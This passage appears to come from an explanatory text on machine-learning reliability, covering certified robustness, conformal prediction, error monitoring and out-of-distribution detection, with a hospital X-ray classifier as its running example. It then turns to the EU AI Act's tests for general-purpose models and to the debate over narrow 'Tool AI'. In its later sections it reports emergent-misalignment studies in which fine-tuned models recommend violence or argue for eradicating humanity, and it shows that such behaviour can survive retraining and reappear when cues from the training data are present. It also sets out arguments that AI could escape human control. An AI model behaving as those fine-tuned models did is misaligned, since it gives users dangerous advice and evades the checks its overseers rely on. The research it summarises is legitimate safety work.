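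Nobody can compute p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels all of 1,000 noisy copies of a film "pneumonia". By the rule of three, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.4.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results by choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
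|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls. In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify full-size ImageNet pictures.

### Why the radius does not reach another hospital

A radius of 1.4 is tiny compared with the differences between hospitals. Suppose the X-ray films are greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels. If a new scanner makes every pixel two levels out of 255 brighter, which no radiologist would notice, the film moves by 2/255 × 224, or about 1.8, which is already outside the radius. Shifting a film sideways by one pixel moves it by about 4.4 if neighbouring pixels typically differ by five levels. Films of two different patients are much further apart, so the certified regions around the first hospital's films contain practically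 none of the second hospital's.

The second hospital could calculate a new radius for each of its own films. But a radius only measures how stable the answer is, and a wrong answer can be stable. A program that outputs "no pneumonia" for every film has an infinite radius on each one, yet it misses every patient who has pneumonia.

The method does not cover seasonal changes. A label shift in summer makes more of the alarms false but does not change the certified radii.

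Researchers have tried to verify networks against more realistic changes. One set of questions in the 2026 contest concerned cameras that turn very slightly or move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Of 100 questions, the best programs proved that the label stayed the same in 93 and found counterexamples in six. Another set used a second network that had learned from examples how to slant handwritten digits. Several programs settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. These proofs cover the slants that the second network can produce. For a new scanner, developers would need films from that scanner to train such a network, and they would have no proof that it could imitate everything the scanner does.

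### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. It works with any classifier that gives each label a probability, and it requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the developers did not use in training. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each calibration case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the correct answer surprised the classifier.
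2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct.
4. Output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The set then has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label. The proof assumes that the 999 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest, and ties can only raise that chance. In general, with n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, because i.i.d. cases are always exchangeable.

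This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces large sets. A good classifier can produce empty sets if the target is too low. The X-ray classifier labels 94% of films correctly, so its single answers already exceed the 90% target. Suppose the 900th score is 0.4, so that the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.6. A film with a 55% probability of pneumonia then gets an empty set. The hospital should set a higher target for this classifier, such as 99%. The threshold is then the 990th score, perhaps 0.8, and the same film gets both labels, which signals that a radiologist should decide.

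The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases, the long-run hit rate for a particular calibration set will usually be between 88% and 92%.

More seriously, the guarantee applies to an average over patients. Suppose 5% of cases are portable films and the prediction sets never contain the correct label for them. If the sets contain it for 94.7% of the other films, the overall rate is 0.95 × 94.7%, or about 90%, and the guarantee holds. If a fifth of patients had pneumonia, it would also hold if the sets contained the correct label for every healthy patient but for only half of those with pneumonia.

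Developers can calibrate each recorded group separately. About 50 of the 999 calibration films would be portable, and the threshold for portable films would be the 46th smallest of those 50 scores. The guarantee would then apply to portable films on their own, but with so few calibration films, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

### When the new cases are different

Exchangeability fails when the second hospital's films differ from the calibration films. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a close relative of conformal prediction under such a shift. They calibrated it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs so that, with 95% confidence, its prediction sets would miss the correct label at most 10% of the time. They then added artificial fog at three strengths, and only the thickest consistently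 raised the miss rate by more than five percentage points. Fog did less harm when they asked for larger sets to begin with. The promised limit can therefore still hold after some shifts, but the guarantee does not cover any of them.

Weighted conformal prediction handles one kind of shift by applying importance weighting to the calibration cases. Suppose the prediction sets include the truth for 50% of portable films and 92.1% of the others. Average coverage is then 90% at the first hospital, where 5% of films are portable, but only 71% at the second, where half are. Using the weights from the earlier example of these two hospitals raises the threshold until average coverage at the second is 90% again.

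The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the shift is a covariate shift. Another version handles label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that nobody can verify these assumptions and that real changes often violate both, for example when a disease becomes more common and its symptoms also change.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In this example, the 999 calibration films provide only as much information as about 190 equally weighted ones. If the second hospital has bright films that the first could never produce, their correct weight is infinite, and the method can only output both labels, which always include the correct one but don't indicate which it is.

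Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumptions about the data altogether, but it needs the correct label after each case. It adjusts the miss rate it aims for as it goes along:

next target = current target + γ × (10% − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last set left out the correct label and 0 if it did not, and γ (gamma) is a small step such as 0.01. After a miss the target falls, so the next sets become larger. After a hit it rises a little.

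Over T cases, the target changes by a total of γ × (10% × T − number of misses). It can hardly leave the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the method outputs every label and cannot miss, so the next step raises the target, and above 1 it outputs none and always misses, so the next step lowers it. If the target starts at 10% and γ is 0.01, the actual miss rate is therefore within 91/T of 10%. After 10,000 cases that is less than one percentage point, however much the patients, the scanners or the disease changed.

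This guarantee is stronger than the original because it holds under any shift, but weaker because it applies only to the average over a long period. A program could satisfy it without using the films, by outputting every label for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth. In most hospitals the correct diagnosis also arrives days after the film, if at all, so the adjustments lag.

### Monitoring the error rate

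A hospital can watch for signs that the classifier has become worse, instead of guaranteeing its performance in advance. Repeating an ordinary statistical test does not work, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on new films every week, has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use sequential tests, which stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. The user chooses a tolerance for increases in error, such as five percentage points. The method calculates an upper limit on the original error from the old test set. After each new batch, it calculates a lower limit on the error since monitoring began and raises an alarm if this exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. If the true error has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance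 of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user also chooses.

A simple version divides the risk of a false alarm among the weeks, giving week i a share proportional to 1/i². These shares have a finite sum, so monitoring can continue forever. For the X-ray classifier, the upper limit on the original error is about 9%, so the alarm level is 14%. Suppose doctors establish the correct diagnosis for 100 films a week, and a new scanner has raised the error to 25%. If δ is 5%, the lower limits on the new error after the first three weeks are 10.5%, 13.2% and 14.7%, so the alarm comes in the third week. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more refined limits, which detect changes sooner.

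The method assumes that the cases are independent, but their distribution may keep changing. A long period of good performance can delay the alarm by diluting the average. If the classifier ran at 6% for a year before the new scanner arrived, the simple version would take another 64 weeks to raise the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step. This detects recent changes much faster, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. It guarantees instead that the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

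In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. The network still worked on some of the distorted digits. Only moving the digit to a different position consistently did serious harm, though a person would arguably notice that change least. A test that reacted to any difference in the images would also have raised alarms about the harmless distortions.

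### Labels that come late or not at all

Sequential tests need correct labels, and waiting for those labels increases the harm. If diagnoses take four weeks to confirm, the alarm in the example comes in week seven instead of week three. By then the classifier has misread about 175 of 700 sampled films instead of 75 of 300, and it has misread the hospital's other films at the same rate.

The labels also have to come from a fair sample. If doctors order laboratory tests only for patients the classifier flags, the records will contain its false alarms but hardly any of its misses. The classifier's output can also change the outcome later used as the label, as with the sepsis alerts.

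A hospital without labels can monitor a proxy, such as the share of films that the classifier flags. That share falls when pneumonia becomes rarer, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. It could also stay the same while accuracy fell sharply, if the classifier missed more ill patients and flagged more healthy ones. A change in the proxy is a reason to collect labels, but the hospital still needs those labels to measure accuracy.

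Even when labels arrive promptly, the theorem limits only false alarms. It does not guarantee quick detection of a small or rare deterioration, and deterioration within the tolerance is not supposed to trigger an alarm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch problems earlier than monitoring does, by checking each input before anyone relies on the answer. A detector gives each input a score and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. A driving system could use one to detect that it has left its stated operating conditions. A detector needs no labels in use, but it only estimates whether a particular input resembles the training data, whereas a monitor estimates whether the error rate has risen. Resemblance doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a classifier may be wrong about a familiar film and right about an unfamiliar one.

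Two common kinds of detector use the classifier's own calculations. One rejects inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. The other rejects inputs whose internal features, as computed by the classifier, are too far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither can be reliable, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its labels.

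In one demonstration, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what separates dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling dogs from the three classes used in training, barely better than guessing.

The problem also affects large networks trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. On the harder collections, the classifier still could not clearly separate the two, so the features lacked the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful features raised an ordinary detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the useful features differed between collections, so developers would have to know in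 advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

Confidence is an unreliable sign of whether a film is unusual. The classifier can be unsure about an ordinary film because of a faint shadow, yet certain about a strange one, as the puzzle network was about the nearly finished boards. Li and colleagues report that larger models, more training data and combinations of several networks do not remove the basic problem, though they acknowledge that some detectors achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. The algorithms that accept or reject whole batches of new data do come with proofs, but only for simple kinds of rule.

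A user mostly cares about inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image models, reports that the confidence method had an AUROC of 0.907 for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model classified correctly. Its AUROC for separating the model's wrong answers on familiar images from its right ones was 0.848.

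The share of errors that a detector misses depends on its threshold, so the AUROC alone does not give it. As a rough illustration, suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. If the hospital sets the threshold to reject 5% of the correct answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.848 misses about 58% of the wrong ones. If the hospital rejects 20% of the correct answers, the detector still misses about 27% of the wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.537, the figure for the dogs, it would miss about 93% when 5% of the correct answers are rejected.

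Direct measurements are scarce because researchers usually test the two abilities separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that a system in use receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and describes joint evaluation as more realistic but under-explored. A hospital can run a simple joint test by drawing a random sample of the films the detector accepts and having doctors establish the correct diagnoses. If the classifier were right about all 300 films in such a sample, the rule of three would put its error rate on accepted films at no more than about 1%, as long as the hospital's mix of films stayed the same.

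## Is a general model restricted to one task a narrow system?

Suppose the hospital wants a program that reads radiologists' reports and labels each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". One supplier offers a small classifier trained from scratch for this task. Another offers a general-purpose language model instructed to reply with one of the two labels. Each makes 30 errors on the same 1,000 held-out reports.

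For both products, the hold-out bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the error on future reports from the same distribution is at most about 7%. This assumes that neither model trained on the test reports, which is harder to check for a model trained on text from the web. But the first supplier sells a narrow model and the second sells one function of a general model, so the products could behave very differently if someone pasted in a legal contract by mistake. The small classifier would label it "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", because it can't produce anything else, while the language model might summarise it.

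### What each restriction removes

A supplier can restrict a general model by changing the model, what reaches it or what leaves it.

| Restriction | How it works | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The supplier adds text to every request that tells the model to do one task | Most off-task answers | All the model's abilities, because its internal numbers do not change |
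| Fine-tuning | The supplier trains the model further on examples of one task | Some off-task behaviour, and sometimes some skill | Most other abilities |
| Limited inputs | The product accepts only reports from the hospital's database | Requests that users would otherwise type | The model's response to an unusual report |
| Limited outputs | Ordinary software discards everything except the two labels | All other text | Wrong labels |
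| Limited tools | The model has no access to email, files or the web | Direct actions | Harm from people acting on its answers |

Instructions and fine-tuning change which outputs are likely, but they do not reliably remove a model's abilities. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on 13 narrow datasets, then tested them on science questions, mathematics and following instructions. Averaged over the datasets, the models' general capability changed by between −6.7 and +1.3 percentage points. Training on one subject left most of their other abilities in place.

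A limit on outputs is more dependable because ordinary software enforces it outside the model, and engineers can check that software line by line. If the software passes on only the two labels, the hospital cannot receive legal advice from the product. As far as the hospital can observe, the product is then as narrow as the small classifier.

This solution does not work for a product that writes letters to patients, because nobody can list every acceptable letter in advance. The supplier would need a second program to judge each letter, and that program would have its own error rate.

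### The European Union's test

In a passage quoted by the think tank Open Future (2025), the EU's AI Act also distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. It defines these models by their generality and their ability to "competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields, so the final version covers fewer models.

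The test has exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) cites two examples from the guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech and one trained only to generate speech from text. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds specialised models for image upscaling, weather forecasting and games. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide enough range of tasks.

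The X-ray classifier generates neither language nor pictures, so it does not meet the criterion, no matter how much computation its training took. The language model behind the second supplier's product remains general-purpose even if the product outputs only two labels, because the criterion concerns what the model can do. The product is an AI system, and whether it counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose.

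A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and few companies will come close. Training a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning that model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take nearly two million times less computation than the one-third threshold. Yet a dataset of that size can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task it was fine-tuned for.

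The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The guidelines specify an amount of computation but not how many tasks make a "wide range", so borderline models still need individual assessment.

### Training on insecure code

*Emergent misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, showed how far the effects of narrow training can spread. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses did not warn them about it.

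The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some answers recommended violence, gave dangerous advice or argued for eradicating humanity. The training data contained none of this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how widespread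 the effect was, although neither set represents what ordinary users ask.

In one control, GPT-4o did not become misaligned after the same kind of training on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the model again did not seem to become misaligned, so the context of the flawed code mattered as well as the code itself.

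Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples (the second control) did give misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training data.

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

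The OpenAI study also offers an explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They called one of them a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is better evidence that it causes misaligned answers than a correlation would be.

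If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning strengthened a general pattern that GPT-4o had learned from its original training data. An X-ray classifier trained from scratch on wrong labels would give wrong diagnoses, but it would have no such pattern to strengthen and no way to recommend violence.

Most of the harmful training data in these experiments came from language models told to produce it. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from natural, human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The experiments show that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

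### Why the coding score does not reveal it

A test of the fine-tuned task draws its cases from coding requests, so questions about money or power have practically no chance of appearing. The same was true of nearly solved boards in the puzzle network's test. Two models that write identical code get identical scores, even if one gives dangerous answers to everything else. Adding coding problems reduces the margin of error in the coding score but provides no information about the other answers.

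Schreiber and Goldstein found that a model's performance on the task it is fine-tuned for can have little to do with its behaviour elsewhere. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and tested each copy on writing insecure code and on 240 unfinished sentences designed to reveal misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, but was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply as it learned the remaining 7%.

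Across all models, the average correlation between progress on the task and the alignment results was only 0.07. The average correlation with truthfulness was higher, at 0.62, so a task score can provide some information about certain side effects.

One recommendation is to stop training early. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. In five of those runs, a developer could have avoided the misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the task performance. But to know when to stop, developers have to test the model on something other than the task.

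Early stopping also failed when the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and test questions about harm and safety. A model that answers those questions dangerously may be doing what it was trained to do, so the result is weaker evidence that training changed unrelated behaviour.

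### Which models are affected, and for how long

Emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but training on insecure code caused it in both runs for only two of 12 open models, and in one run for three others. Those two were the only instruction-trained models among the 12 with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested: two GPT models and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

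Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items, and excluded items from the same field as the training data. After training on insecure code, their models gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but their scores on the wider test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The rate of discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the gap between its starting value and 100%, for example from 10% to about 26%.

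A fine-tuned model can do well on the standard questions even though its behaviour has changed. Even when two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, they usually differed substantially in at least one of the eight behaviours. Controls trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the results. But the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once. The model with the largest average shift had also lost almost seven points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

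Fine-tuning on other subjects can also have large effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data, 27% to 35% of a model's answers to prompts outside the training subject were misaligned.

Emergent misalignment at first seems easy to remove. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that 40 were enough for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which then stayed aligned through another attempt to misalign it. The paper suggests that the effect is brittle and superficial.

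Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such training removes the problem. After training on up to 10,000 examples of harmless conversation, some of their models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the earlier coding data. Mixing harmless and harmful examples in one dataset had a similar result. For GPT-4o, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. With cues from the training data, the rate was 25%, and still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

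The researchers describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. But the finding is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes a general model into a product, because the product's everyday inputs are supposed to resemble its training data. Cues that bring the misalignment back may therefore be common in use but missing from a general safety test.

### Are narrow systems safer?

Some researchers want society to rely on limited systems instead of building AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A chess engine plays better than any person but can only play chess. A general chatbot covers many subjects but can still depend on a person to direct it. Aguirre expects that humans could not control a system that matched or exceeded the best of them in all three, and that it would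 eventually replace people.

He proposes building "Tool AI", which can be very powerful as long as it does not combine all three properties. A system can meet this condition by being narrow or by working under close human supervision. To prevent systems from combining all three, he would cap the computation used to train and run AI and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that do. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.

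Drexler made a related argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he described "comprehensive AI services". Each service would produce a limited result, such as a circuit design or a translated book, with limited time and resources. Other services would develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually perform any task that an AGI could, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

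Part of the case for narrow systems rests on their limited outputs. If a program can output only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", people can list what it can do and plan for its errors. A general model has this advantage only when something outside the model limits its outputs and tools. The experiments with insecure code are good evidence that training a model on one task is not an adequate substitute for those limits.

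The first reply is that a narrow system can still do great harm within its task. The algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs had one kind of output and took no action by itself, yet it gave Black patients lower priority for extra care than equally ill white patients. A narrow range of outputs limits the kinds of harm a system can do directly, but not how many people it affects. Aguirre accepts that tools will be disruptive, and argues that governments can manage their risks as they do those of other powerful technologies.

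A second reply is that narrow systems can be combined. Suppose a hospital links one service that reads reports, another that chooses antibiotics and a third that orders them, and each is correct in 98% of its own test cases. If their errors are independent, all three are correct for about 94% of patients. This figure may be too high, because the antibiotic service was tested on doctors' diagnoses and now receives another program's labels. If the hospital adds a language model that decides which services to use and in what order, the combined system may perform tasks that nobody specified or tested.

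The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems treat linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Drexler would agree that combined services can be general, since that is his proposal. The disagreement is over whether the combination would start to act like a single agent with its own goals, and testing the services separately cannot settle that.

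The third reply is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only advise people will lose out to agents, which act for themselves, because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents would become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

Some evidence for this pressure comes from Aguirre, who reported in early 2025 that the major AI companies were concentrating vast resources on autonomous systems. Their spending shows that they expected autonomy to be valuable, but not that agents are better for every purpose. A hospital that is liable for wrong diagnoses may want a doctor to approve every diagnosis. Pressure for autonomy also need not produce general systems, since Waymo's taxis operate without a human driver but only drive.

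Aguirre agrees that competition pushes companies towards AGI, so he wants legal limits rather than relying on voluntary restraint. Gwern's argument counts against this plan only if governments cannot enforce those limits. Aguirre thinks they can, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. That claim and his claim that the alternative is a loss of human control are both predictions about politics as well as technology, and no test of present narrow systems can confirm either.

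Computation is also an imperfect measure of what he wants to limit. The EU guidelines need an exception for speech transcription because a model can exceed 10^23 operations and still do only one thing. A cap on computation alone would restrict a large enough transcription model but could allow a smaller model with a much wider range of abilities.
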